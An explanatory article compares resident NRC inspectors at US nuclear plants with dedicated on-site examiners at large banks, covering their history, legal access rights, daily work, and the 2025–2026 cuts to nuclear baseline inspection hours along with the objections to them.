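# Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Plants and On-Site Examiners at Large Banks

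## What are resident inspectors and on-site bank examiners, and why do they exist?

In the United States, some government overseers work permanently inside the firms they oversee. A resident inspector works at a nuclear power plant and inspects it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors. An on-site examiner works for a federal bank regulator, is assigned to one large bank, and does most of the job on its premises. Both practice continuous supervision, in which a standing team gathers information all year instead of making periodic visits. The plant's owner remains responsible for running the reactor, and the bank's managers remain responsible for its loans and trades.

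A resident inspector may start the day in the control room by reading the operators' log of what they have done. The inspector may then watch a crew test or repair an important safety system, walk through part of the plant to look at the equipment, ask workers whether they have concerns, and check the file of known faults to see whether the owner has fixed them. The NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors in a December 2022 background paper, with at least two at each plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites. They take safety complaints from employees and give the agency its first evaluation when something goes wrong. Their assessments go into quarterly reports that anyone can read, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* page.

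Bank examiners spend much of their time reading the bank's internal management and audit reports and meeting the people who run its businesses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed examinations of seven large banks for its report *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000). At one bank, examiners noticed a large trading loss in the bank's own data and decided to examine the trading operation more closely. At another, they visited the offices that reviewed the bank's lending, asked managers and staff how the reviews worked, and checked the answers against randomly selected files. They found that the bank was getting its asset appraisals too late, and the bank clarified its policy.

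A bank's charter, its licence to operate, determines which agency sends the examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. It also supervises every bank holding company, the type of parent company that owns most American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. In a large banking group, the OCC can therefore supervise the main bank while the Federal Reserve supervises the parent. For nuclear plants, one agency, the NRC, writes the safety rules, grants the licences and inspects the plants.

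### Nuclear plants: from the regional office to the site

Until the late 1970s, nuclear inspectors worked out of five regional offices and visited the plants. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), Ernst Volgenau, who ran the NRC's inspection office, told the agency's commissioners how little of the plants inspectors saw. An inspector spent about a quarter of the working year on site and most of the rest in the regional office, preparing inspections and writing them up. An operating reactor typically received two inspections a month, each lasting two or three days. Inspectors spent only 20 to 30 per cent of their time on site watching work or taking independent measurements, or 5 to 8 per cent of their total working hours.

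Inspectors spent most of their remaining time on site on procedures, management controls and records, which the plant's owner wrote. The agency held that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". In its view, safety comes from sound design, competent people and good management, so an inspector should check that the owner's system of control works rather than try to approve every component. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it depends heavily on the owner's paperwork being accurate and complete. An inspector present four to six days a month had few chances to compare the paperwork with the work itself. Volgenau's staff openly stated a second motive. They argued that an inspection programme that failed to convince the public would remain under suspicion, however good its technical basis.

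The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already begun testing a remedy in June 1974 by posting inspectors near plants, as Lochbaum (2014) recounts in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Two inspectors covered four sites between them until October 1976. The staff who evaluated the trial concluded that it made better use of inspectors' time. They also noticed that plant owners gave more weight to the regulations as plant staff had more contact with inspectors, and that owners accepted the inspector more readily, which made records easier to obtain.

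Volgenau's office then compared five ways of organising inspection, with projections for fiscal year 1981.

| Option | Inspection office staff | Cost ($ million) | Hours on site (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from regional offices, as before | 925 | 43.1 | 175 |
| Inspectors living near clusters of plants | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375 |
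| Inspectors on site 24 hours a day at operating reactors | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825 |
| Full-time inspectors, plus one in each control room 24 hours a day | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320 |

Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at every site. They would cost roughly 30 per cent more than regional visits, but were expected to spend more than twice as many hours on site and do eight times as much direct observation and measurement. Round-the-clock presence would have doubled the hours again, but Volgenau doubted that the extra hours would add much confidence. Little of significance happened outside the main shifts, and a highly qualified inspector would find the job dull. GAO's auditors later called the criteria behind the comparison very subjective, and two inspectors at four sites were thin evidence for a national programme. But most of the support for the recommendation came from the figures on time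 spent at the plants, which did not depend on the trial.

The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977. The first 20 on-site inspectors took up their posts in fiscal 1978, and the NRC meant to have at least one at every site in fiscal 1981, according to an agency history of the programme attached to Callan's paper for the commissioners, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997). The programme was therefore already under way when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, but the accident sped it up. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) describes an agency under extreme pressure to post inspectors much sooner than it had intended. The NRC now wanted 174 of them by the end of fiscal 1981, one for each reactor in operation or testing and another to take charge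 of each site. GAO's auditors thought it would be a mistake to fill those posts with people who lacked the training. By 1981, Lochbaum writes, every operating site had resident inspectors.

Regional inspectors kept travelling to plants after residents were introduced. A resident is a generalist who knows one plant well, while the regional offices supply specialists in particular branches of engineering who see many plants and can compare them. Early accounts differ on whether the residents' presence had the intended effect. The NRC wrote in an early report on the programme that it already relied less on reviewing records, because the resident was there to watch the work. GAO's auditors found the first residents busy with routine checks, mostly of records, and short of time to follow up their own suspicions. The auditors' evidence included the residents' answers to an NRC questionnaire, in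 which one complained of inspection procedures of a "cookbook nature". The NRC agreed in principle that residents should mainly observe, and was adjusting the programme.

### Banks: from the yearly examination to the standing team

Federal bank examination is more than a century older. The OCC's *History of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* dates both the agency's first Comptroller and its first completed examination of a national bank to 1863. The early examiners travelled from bank to bank and worked rather like independent contractors. The banks paid them directly, at $5 a day plus $2 for every 25 miles, according to the OCC. Through the early 1970s, regulators examined every bank about once a year, whatever its size or condition, according to *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the banking crises of the 1980s.

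The agencies first moved away from the yearly visit in the mid-1970s, when they began to put more weight on off-site surveillance, the analysis of figures that banks reported. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* describes how computers made this attractive and government hiring limits made it hard to avoid. The OCC's examiner force shrank by 20 per cent while the number of troubled banks rose, and banks and thrifts (savings institutions) then failed in numbers unseen since the Great Depression. By the end of the 1980s the OCC had concluded that off-site monitoring could complement on-site examination but not replace it, and had placed examiners inside the 11 largest banks. The failures had other causes too, including a tax-driven boom in commercial property, and nobody can say how many a larger examiner force would have prevented.

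During the 1990s these postings grew into teams. Before the OCC restructured its supervision, each of the 12 largest national banking companies had an examiner on site at its main bank, according to American Banker's *OCC Restructures Supervision Of Big Banks, Trading Activities*. Under the new scheme, a team dedicated to one company would examine all of it from its headquarters city, even if the company owned 37 banks in 12 states. "They'll know the bank," an OCC spokeswoman said. According to GAO, the OCC formally established its large-bank programme in 1995.

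The Federal Reserve started later and relied less on resident examiners. GAO dates its programme to 1997, while DeFerrari and Palmer's *Supervision of Large Complex Banking Organizations* dates it to 1999. They are probably referring to different steps, since guidance in 1997 covered institutions with more than $1 billion in assets and further guidance in 1999 covered the very largest. The 1999 guidance (Federal Reserve, 1999) called for each institution to have a senior supervisor as its central point of contact and a dedicated team with specialised skills. These teams were not necessarily resident, and in January 2000 GAO found the Federal Reserve still doing much of its oversight from its own offices, while the OCC kept full-time examiners at the banks. In 2002 the FDIC assigned examiners to each of the eight largest institutions it insured, all of which other agencies supervised. By 2008,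 according to its *2008 Annual Report* (2008), the OCC had teams of resident examiners working full-time at its large and midsize banks, though about two thirds of its examiners still worked on community banks from field offices across the country.

The timing reflects both the growth of the largest banks and the speed at which their risks could change, which mattered at least as much. Mergers had made the largest banks much larger, and the top 25 organisations' share of the industry's assets rose from about 22 per cent in 1990 to 54 per cent in 1998. A traditional examination established what a bank's assets were worth on a particular date, largely by going through loan files. Supervisors could learn a good deal this way about a bank that made loans and waited for repayment, but much less about one that traded heavily in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something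 else), because such a bank could take on quite different risks soon after the examiners left. DeFerrari and Palmer, both on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, wrote that the yearly process "would no longer be an effective way" to judge the condition of many banks. Large banks had also begun to manage lending or trading as a single business across many legal entities, so an examiner who looked at one entity at a time could miss how the risks combined.

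A 1991 law still generally requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, and at the largest banks the standing team's work is in addition to that minimum. Future staffing is uncertain. Tarullo's 2026 article *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve plan to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

### The case for staying, and the worry about it

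Both systems exist for much the same reasons. A reactor site and a global bank are each too complicated to learn in a few days. GAO noted in 1983 that a resident inspector typically needed one to two years to become fully acquainted with a plant, and someone who visits a few days a month may never get there. Conditions can also deteriorate between visits, and the firm holds most of the information that would reveal it. Tarullo, who teaches law at Harvard, argues that regulators want to limit the risk that a bank fails but can't measure it directly, so they rely on substitutes such as the amount of capital a bank must hold. A bank can satisfy the substitute while its real risk grows, and outsiders can't easily tell because its balance sheet is opaque to them, so someone has to look inside the bank and exercise judgement.

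The expense of permanent on-site supervision is justified only because a failure can hurt people outside the firm. A reactor accident can expose the surrounding population to radiation, and the collapse of a very large bank can spread through the financial system and leave taxpayers paying part of the cost. Regulators can also afford to keep staff on site permanently only because there are few sites to cover. The United States had about 70 licensed nuclear plants in 1979, and in 1999 the large-bank programmes of the OCC and the Federal Reserve each covered about 30 institutions, out of some 6,800 independent banking organisations.

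The NRC put inspectors on site to rely less on the owner's records, whereas bank regulators came to rely more on the bank's own systems as they built their standing teams. They were shifting at the time from checking loans to checking whether the bank's risk controls worked. In one of the examinations that GAO reviewed, examiners chose not to single out commercial property loans for testing, partly because the bank's internal audit had found no systemic weakness in its loans. GAO listed the risk that such systems might influence examiners' judgement too much as a challenge for both agencies. A nuclear inspector on site can check a repair against the paperwork, while a bank examiner mainly gains regular contact with managers and quick access to internal reports, so the information still comes from the bank.

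The standing worry about permanent presence is regulatory capture, in which a regulator acts in the interest of the firms it oversees instead of the public. Even without a bribe or the promise of a job, people who spend years among a firm's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do, which is known as cultural capture. The NRC's planners saw this danger from the start, and Volgenau's comparison listed the "greatest possibility of loss of objectivity" as a disadvantage of the option it recommended. GAO's auditors described in 1979 how it might happen. A resident would soon be on first-name terms with many of the plant's employees, might begin to feel part of its organisation, and could end up defending it against outsiders, because questions about the plant would sound like questions about the inspector's own judgement. Congress raised the same concern when it asked the NRC for a report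 on the programme, which the agency delivered in March 1980. The safeguards in that report included a limit of three years at any one plant, which the NRC has since lengthened to seven.

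## What does a resident inspector at a nuclear plant see and do?

A resident inspector may go almost anywhere in the plant that its employees may go, and nobody there may warn colleagues that the inspector is coming. Both rules come from a federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70 (FindLaw's copy, as of January 2025). The plant's owner must open its records, premises and activities to NRC inspectors. It must also give residents "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety.

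The owner must also provide the inspectors with a rent-free office for their exclusive use, with heating, lighting and cleaning. The regulation suggests 250 square feet at a site with one reactor. The office must be convenient to the plant, and people outside must not be able to see or overhear the inspectors. The NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment.

The ban on warnings applies only at power reactors. Employees and contractors there may not announce that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to. A guard at the gate may not phone ahead, for example, though staff may still recognize the inspector. Inspectors who travel from a regional office normally announce their visits so that the owner can prepare documents and make the right staff available. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the inspection manual chapter that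 has governed operating reactors since 1 July 2026, says this policy does not apply to residents.

Owners and inspectors have disagreed about how quickly a plant must give inspectors "immediate" access. Older NRC guidance quotes an owner who wanted to escort inspectors around the plant and thought a minor delay was acceptable if someone had to call in an escort outside working hours. The agency's lawyers issued guidance on the wording because its regional offices were concerned.

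### The working day

Residents spend much of their time keeping track of the plant. The NRC calls this work plant status and does not count it as inspection. The routine, set out in the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), includes a walk through the control room. There the resident looks for alarms, equipment in an unexpected position and readings that do not fit what the reactor is doing, and talks to the operators if they have time. A plant's licence specifies which equipment must be working and what the owner has to do when some of it is not. The resident checks which of these restrictions apply that day and whether the operators are meeting them.

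Several times a week, the resident reads the control room logs and compares them with what the panels show, paying particular attention to leakage. A reactor's cooling system always loses a little water, and operators can account for most of it, but a rise in the unexplained part may mean that the pipes or vessel holding the coolant are deteriorating. The NRC wants residents to look more closely at a significant upward trend, especially once the unexplained leakage exceeds a tenth of a gallon a minute.

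Residents also sit in on the owner's meetings, such as the daily planning meeting and the shift handover. They go mainly to learn which jobs carry the most risk, so they can decide where to spend their time.

Every plant keeps a database in which workers record faults, mistakes and anything out of place. Residents screen each new entry, either on a computer or at the meeting where managers review the entries. They look for patterns, such as a pump that keeps failing or a fault that the owner seems to have come to accept. They also check whether problems they have noticed themselves appear in the database. If a resident finds a leak that no worker has reported, the missing entry may be more serious than the leak, because the owner depends on the database to find and fix its own problems.

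On tours, residents concentrate on areas with important safety equipment, especially places they have not visited during other inspections. Corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water and charred cable insulation are obvious warning signs. A resident may also notice scaffolding that could obstruct a safety system, an unsecured door to a high-radiation area, or a worker who looks too tired to work safely. Some rooms are inaccessible while the reactor runs, so residents arrange to enter them when they open, often during refuelling. Where radiation is too high for a visit, they may have to rely on the owner's photographs and video. They can also accompany an operator on rounds, which is a good way to hear about unrecorded faults and improvised fixes.

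If an issue that comes up during plant status work will take more than about half an hour, the resident switches to a formal inspection procedure and records the time under that procedure. Inspection reports need not mention plant status work, so part of what residents do leaves no public record. The NRC allows 754 hours a year for plant status work at a site with one reactor, 804 at a site with two and 1,114 at a site with three. At a two-reactor site, that is about 15 hours a week, shared between two people.

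Residents may not tell managers what to do, help improve a draft document or pass on how another owner handles the same problem. The one exception to their role as observers is that they must alert the owner's staff at once if they see an unsafe practice, or a violation that could lead to one, even if doing so weakens a later enforcement case. The NRC forbids inspectors to let a dangerous mistake go ahead in order to document it.

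### Quarters, nights and emergencies

Residents fit their formal inspections around this routine and normally report on them every quarter. In that time they might watch operators test an emergency pump, follow an urgent repair, or walk along a safety system to confirm that its valves are in the right position. They keep the owner informed as they go, under a principle of "no surprises", and present their preliminary results at a closing meeting. Managers in the regional office can still change how the NRC describes a problem before the report comes out. A separate process covers what happens after a problem is recorded.

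The plant is the inspectors' regular workplace, but they are not always there. At a site with two or more residents, at least one of them or a qualified substitute should be present during normal working hours, Monday to Friday. The NRC tries to avoid gaps of more than three consecutive working days, though it allows longer ones for some training. If no qualified inspector is available, someone else who knows plant operations well can fill in. Residents keep working during a government shutdown.

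Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, in sessions of several hours and at times the owner cannot predict. Visiting inspectors' hours count towards the 50. Nights (6 p.m. to 6 a.m.) and weekends add up to roughly 5,600 hours a year, so the minimum covers less than 1 per cent of them. This is in line with Volgenau's 1977 advice against round-the-clock inspection. A few unpredictable visits can still discourage night crews from cutting corners, but the resident learns about most of what happens at night from the logs the next day.

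When something goes wrong, residents do most of the NRC's early work on site. During the event, residents in the control room are expected to stay out of the operators' way. After a straightforward automatic shutdown, they check whether any safety equipment also failed or an operator made matters worse. They pass the details to risk analysts, who estimate the conditional core damage probability, or the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already happened. Managers use that estimate, along with other criteria, to decide whether to send a special team and how senior it should be.

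### The baseline inspection

Every operating plant gets the same minimum programme of inspections, however well it performs. The NRC organises the programme around seven "cornerstones" of safety. Four of them concern the reactor:

- initiating events, where the aim is to prevent upsets that could challenge the safety systems
- mitigating systems, the equipment that has to work if an accident begins
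- barrier integrity, the soundness of the fuel cladding, cooling system and containment building that hold radioactive material in
- emergency preparedness

Two more cover the radiation exposure of workers and of the public, and the last is security.

For each cornerstone, the NRC decided what it needed to know and how to find out. Owners report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors check a sample of the figures. Inspectors also examine what the indicators don't measure, such as whether engineers designed a modification correctly. These baseline inspections are supposed to detect signs of trouble. If they do, the NRC can send more inspectors, outside the baseline programme, to find the cause.

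The inspection procedure for each subject sets the number of samples to take. A sample is one item inspected, such as a single equipment test or one area of the plant checked for fire hazards. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), risk helps to determine which subjects belong in the programme, how often inspectors look at each one, how many samples they take and which items they choose. Each plant has a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could lead to core damage and how likely those combinations are. Inspectors use it to find the pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure would matter most.

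The NRC calls this a "smart" sample rather than a random one. It reasons that if the owner handles the most important items properly, its processes are probably sound. This is a sensible use of the few hours available, but a clean result is weak statistical evidence about the equipment that nobody inspected. The method also depends on the risk model. The NRC warns inspectors that risk rankings do not fully capture the importance of passive components and may give no direct insight into external hazards, and tells them not to rely on the rankings alone.

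Residents do much of the everyday reactor safety work, while regional specialists carry out in-depth inspections of radiation protection, emergency preparedness and security. Specialists also lead engineering inspections, which were the programme's largest single effort until 2026. In every four-year period, one team spent 490 hours on a comprehensive inspection and smaller teams did three narrower ones of 210 hours each. Residents and specialists are supposed to work together. Visiting inspectors contact the senior resident before they come, and the senior resident can suggest where to look.

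### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Congress and the White House both pushed the NRC to inspect less. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to identify improvements to its oversight and inspection programmes, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The first change took effect on 1 July 2025. Inspectors had normally aimed for a nominal number of samples between each procedure's minimum and maximum. They now take the minimum unless they have a reason to do more, such as the importance of the equipment or the owner's recent performance.

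The NRC's senior staff official proposed the larger changes to the commissioners in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). The paper proposed dropping five separate procedures for residents, including those on flood protection and maintenance effectiveness, and moving their most important parts into other procedures. Residents would also stop logging separate hours for a quarterly control room observation, since they watch operators there anyway. Specialists would make fewer, smaller or less frequent inspections and do some radiation inspection work entirely from documents and video calls.

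The staff assumed that at least two residents would stay at every operating site. They would have less to do, so the staff's plan gave them some of the specialists' work. Residents would spend 40 to 80 hours a year on engineering inspections and about 60 on subjects such as emergency preparedness, security and the retraining of reactor operators. They would use any remaining time to cover for absent colleagues or help with extra inspections at their site. The staff called this extra capacity essential because they expected the regional offices to have fewer people to send.

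On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the plan with two significant amendments, which the agency's acting secretary recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection, every two years, of how each owner finds and fixes its problems. The commissioners kept it but made it smaller and narrower and moved it to every three years. They cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. King had wanted to replace the existing ones with a single 175-hour inspection every year, and the commissioners made it every three years. They also ordered training for residents who take on specialists' work.

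The revised manual took effect on 1 July. It provides for two residents at sites with one or two reactors and three at sites with three, although managers can approve exceptions. It also lets a resident stay at one site for up to ten years, up from seven. The promise of two residents covers only today's large water-cooled reactors. King left open whether new reactor types will have residents. The NRC was still developing the oversight programme that would address this.

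### What the 38 per cent measures

The NRC announced the result as a 38 per cent cut in baseline inspection hours. King's figures, in hours per site per year, are as follows.

| Inspection area | January 2025 | Staff proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 | −348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −44 |
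| Security | 287 | 149 | −138 |
| Problem resolution, performance indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −773 |

The 38 per cent reduction is measured from the nominal programme of 1 January 2025, before inspectors switched to minimum samples. It therefore combines cuts that had already happened with those the commissioners approved in March. It also includes security cuts that the staff proposed in a separate paper, without which the reduction would have been about 31 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains these three parts, but a reader of the headline could easily credit the whole reduction to one vote.

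The commissioners' amendments changed the total again. Spreading the 175-hour engineering inspection over three years removes about 117 hours a year. Keeping the team inspection of problem resolution adds back 35 hours, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by two NRC engineers, Obadina and Siwy. The NRC later reset that inspection's hours to fit a single week. On the engineers' numbers, a typical site would get about 1,160 hours a year, and the cut would be closer to 42 per cent than 38.

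The programme required about 2,165 hours of inspection a year when it began in 2000, and 2,012 immediately before the latest cuts. King bases the second figure on a site with two pressurised water reactors, though his table has 2,018 and he does not explain the difference. The staff's proposal of 1,245 hours is 42 per cent below the 2000 level. It amounts to about 24 hours a week, compared with 39 before the latest cuts.

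Two residents working 40 hours a week are paid for 4,160 hours a year. If they did every baseline inspection at a two-reactor site themselves, which they do not, the 1,245 hours of inspection and 804 hours of plant status would fill about half of that time. The rest has to cover leave, training, preparation, report writing and events, and only some of the event work counts as baseline inspection. The 38 per cent therefore does not show how often an inspector is at the plant, and the allowance for plant status has not been cut.

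Most of the reduction is in the work of visiting specialists. King puts the total cut at 773 hours, of which 232 are a net reduction in the residents' own baseline work. A plant's owner will see its residents about as often as before, but will see the specialists much less.

### Reasons and objections

The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer while the amount of inspection has hardly changed. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program". The staff relied on a 25-year decline in serious events and findings. They also identified inspections that rarely found anything, and some inspectors agreed that particular tasks were not worth the time. Several told the staff that they spent more time checking performance indicators than the importance of this work for safety justified.

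These are good reasons for some cut, but they don't show how large it should be. King acknowledges that nobody can calculate from the trends how many inspection hours a plant needs. Good performance under the old programme also can't show how owners will behave under a lighter one, particularly if inspection helped produce the improvement. The staff's own list of drawbacks includes the risk that inspectors will miss hidden design faults without large teams and be slower to notice early signs of decline.

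The official who signed for Region III, one of the NRC's four regional offices, formally declined to concur with the paper. The staff also considered a written objection to a related change, under which inspectors record most problems in public reports only if they have had an actual effect on safety. Owners must still correct the lesser problems, but outsiders will hear about fewer of them. One dissenting staff member argued that this change, combined with the loss of the problem-resolution team, could let small failings grow before anyone dealt with them.

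That view appears in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, the written vote of one of the five commissioners. Crowell approved the plan but criticised much of it. He called the staff's account of steady inspection hours somewhat misleading, because the hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. The staff's proposal cuts inspection hours by almost half from that peak.

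Crowell disagreed with the staff most strongly over the problem-resolution team. King had cited ten years of results to defend abolishing it. The procedure as a whole had produced 972 findings, more than any other, but only 12 ranked above the lowest level of significance. Residents and other inspectors had found all 12 during their usual work, and the visiting team had found none. Crowell replied that this was a misunderstanding of the team's job, which was to judge whether the owner's whole system for catching problems was healthy, and that inspectors who did not work at the site should make that judgement. He supported a proposal by two other commissioners to keep a smaller version of the team, and it prevailed.

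His point applies to the rest of the plan too. Residents are the inspectors most at risk of the loss of objectivity that Volgenau's staff worried about in 1977, and visits by outsiders are one of the checks on it. If the NRC keeps the residents but cuts the visits, it will still know the plant from day to day, but fewer people will be in a position to notice something that the residents have got used to.

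Crowell wanted engineering specialists to visit every year and opposed any further cut until the NRC had evaluated the new inspection, but the visits will now take place every three years. The existing engineering programme started only in 2023, and the agency was due to review it after its first four-year cycle. Herrera's memorandum replaced that review with one two years after the new inspection begins, and gives no reason for the three-year interval. Under the new procedure, the NRC (2026) tells inspectors to choose subjects based on risk, recent engineering work and the owner's performance. That may make each inspection better targeted, but a faulty modification could now wait up to three years for a specialist team to examine it, unless a resident inspector finds it first.

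Crowell also recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running. He feared that a new wave of reactor projects would divert the agency's staff in the same way. The commissioners' decision gives his concern some support, since in it they told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".

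The commissioners allowed the staff to adjust the programme and to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. The staff aim to finish their main assessment of the changes in December 2028, almost two and a half years after the new manual took effect.

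## How is a very large bank supervised from the inside?

Most of the evidence about a bank's risks is in computer systems and committee papers that the bank controls. Bank examiners therefore depend less on walking around than resident inspectors do, and more on their right to demand documents and answers.

### What examiners may demand

The right to examine national banks comes from 12 U.S.C. 481. An OCC examiner can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The examiner must also look into the bank's affiliates, the other companies in its group, as far as necessary to reveal their dealings with the bank. If an affiliate refuses an examination or withholds information, the bank can forfeit its "rights, privileges, and franchises", which it could not survive. It also faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, a tiny sum for a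 very large bank. Congress raised the maximum from $100 in 1989.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the Federal Reserve has authority over the parent company and can collect the information it needs. In practice, its supervisors can ask for any report or data the firm produces.

Section 481 lets the Comptroller decide how often to examine a bank. Until 1980 the law called for two examinations a year, though the Comptroller could waive some of them. In 1991 Congress added a requirement for a yearly on-site examination (12 U.S.C. 1820(d)). GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) explains that OCC teams meet this requirement at large banks through a series of narrower examinations spread over the year.

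An NRC rule entitles resident inspectors to an office at the plant. Section 481 contains no similar rule for bank examiners, who must do the yearly examination on site but can have their desks elsewhere. The agencies have been free to choose where examiners sit and have disagreed about it for more than a decade.

### The dedicated team

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how these teams worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the 12 regional Reserve Banks that carry out supervision on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. All six authors worked at the New York Fed. They talked to supervisors in 2014 and used internal staffing records, and they aimed to explain the job without judging how well their colleagues did it. The paper describes supervision as it was then, and the Federal Reserve has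 reorganised it since.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve listed 16 firms that it considered most important to the financial system. The New York Fed supervised 12 of them, including Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan Chase. Each member of a firm's dedicated team covered a subject and had a matching set of contacts inside the firm.

| Team member | Subject | Main contacts at the firm |
|---|---|---|
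| Senior supervisory officer | The whole programme | Chief executive and directors |
| Deputy | Daily management of the team | Officers one level below the chief executive |
| Financial analyst | Earnings, capital and liquidity | Chief financial officer |
| Business line specialist | Strategy and results of the main businesses | Heads of those businesses |
| Corporate function specialist | Governance, pay incentives, plans for a possible failure | Chief operating officer |
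| Risk specialist | One type of risk, such as credit or market risk | Internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff |

The teams at these firms had between 9 and 21 members, not counting risk specialists, with an average of 13. The New York Fed's risk departments supplied an average of about nine specialists per firm, though some firms had none. These specialists reported both to the head of the firm's team and to the head of their own department, whose view extended beyond one bank.

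Before 2011, the New York Fed's risk specialists moved from firm to firm as examinations required. The New York Fed then reorganised its supervision in response to the financial crisis and assigned many of them to one firm each for long periods. The share who spent at least two thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

At the OCC, an examiner in charge leads the team, and smaller groups within it each cover a kind of risk, such as capital markets or consumer compliance. GAO counted about 720 large-bank examiners for 20 banks in March 2018, or about 36 per bank, but that total includes specialists called lead experts, who work across several banks.

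When the OCC supervises a group's main bank and the Federal Reserve supervises its parent company, the Federal Reserve is supposed to rely on the OCC's examination reports as far as possible. The two teams meet regularly to exchange information. Some large foreign banks have no dedicated supervisory team for their American business. In 2014, the New York Fed had 32 supervisors for about 25 foreign banking groups outside the top list, and one person might cover several groups.

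### The supervisory year

Each year, the team first assesses the main risks at its firm, based on the firm's businesses, strategy and finances. The head of the team then writes a plan. In 2014, a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System set the final priorities for the firms on the top list and went over the plan with each team twice a year. The firm did not see the plan. Planners tried to leave time for surprises, which was difficult because there was usually more work than the staff could do. The OCC has a similar document, called a supervisory strategy. Lead experts and senior managers review the draft, and the examiner in charge needs approval to make any significant change later.

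The team then spends much of the year reading and talking, which supervisors call continuous monitoring. It receives internal reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, with detailed figures on each business, its risks and the state of its controls. The team pays particular attention to papers written for senior managers and directors, because they show what the decision-makers knew. Nobody can study everything, so team members look mainly for changes and new developments. This is reasonable, but a large risk that has stayed the same for years may get less attention than it should.

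Some meetings with managers have a fixed agenda, while others are open so that managers can bring up what they think matters. Supervisors might ask how a manager became comfortable with a recent decision or what analysis went into it. They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. They also deliver criticism in meetings with senior managers and directors.

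When an issue needs a closer look, the team can request extra data, hold a series of meetings about it and test a limited number of transactions. The New York Fed called this enhanced continuous monitoring. Supervisors often preferred it to a formal examination because they could start sooner and adapt as they went. Either approach could lead to a matter requiring attention or a stronger measure.

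A targeted examination is more structured and covers one product, function or risk. The team writes to the bank to announce the examination and request information, and sets out its questions and methods in a memo. It then does the work, records its conclusions, presents them to the bank at a closing meeting and sends a formal report. Colleagues outside the team review the work at each stage. At the OCC, the lead examiner combines the individual examiners' conclusions into one memo, and specialists and senior managers comment on it before the bank hears the result.

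The bank therefore knows in advance what examiners will look at, whereas staff at a nuclear plant are not allowed to warn one another that the resident inspector has walked in. Advance notice matters less when examiners review a loan file or a year of committee minutes than when inspectors watch a worker do a repair, but it does give the bank time to prepare its explanations.

In a horizontal examination, supervisors look at the same subject at several banks and compare the results. The Federal Reserve also ran large comparative programmes every year. The best known, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, covered 31 firms and tested whether each had enough capital and a sound process for planning it. If the Federal Reserve objected to a firm's plan, the firm faced limits on its dividends and share repurchases. Other programmes covered firms' liquidity (their ability to pay debts as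 they fall due) and their preparations for an orderly failure.

Eisenbach and colleagues show how New York Fed staff divided their time in 2014 among the firms on the top list.

| Activity | Full-time equivalent staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring and all other work | 113 | 60% |
| Horizontal programmes | 30 | 16% |
| Examinations of a single firm | 25 | 13% |
| Enhanced continuous monitoring | 21 | 11% |

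Formal examinations of individual firms took up only about an eighth of staff time. These figures are rough, because staff classified their own hours and the first row includes some work that was not supervision.

The year's work is used to set a rating from 1, the best, to 5. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rated a holding company's risk management, its financial condition and the effect that its other businesses might have on its banks, then gave an overall rating that was generally not a simple average. The team proposed the ratings with written reasons, and the system-wide committee decided, usually considering all the firms on the top list together to keep the standard consistent. Firms keep their ratings confidential, but a poor one can restrict mergers and new branches.

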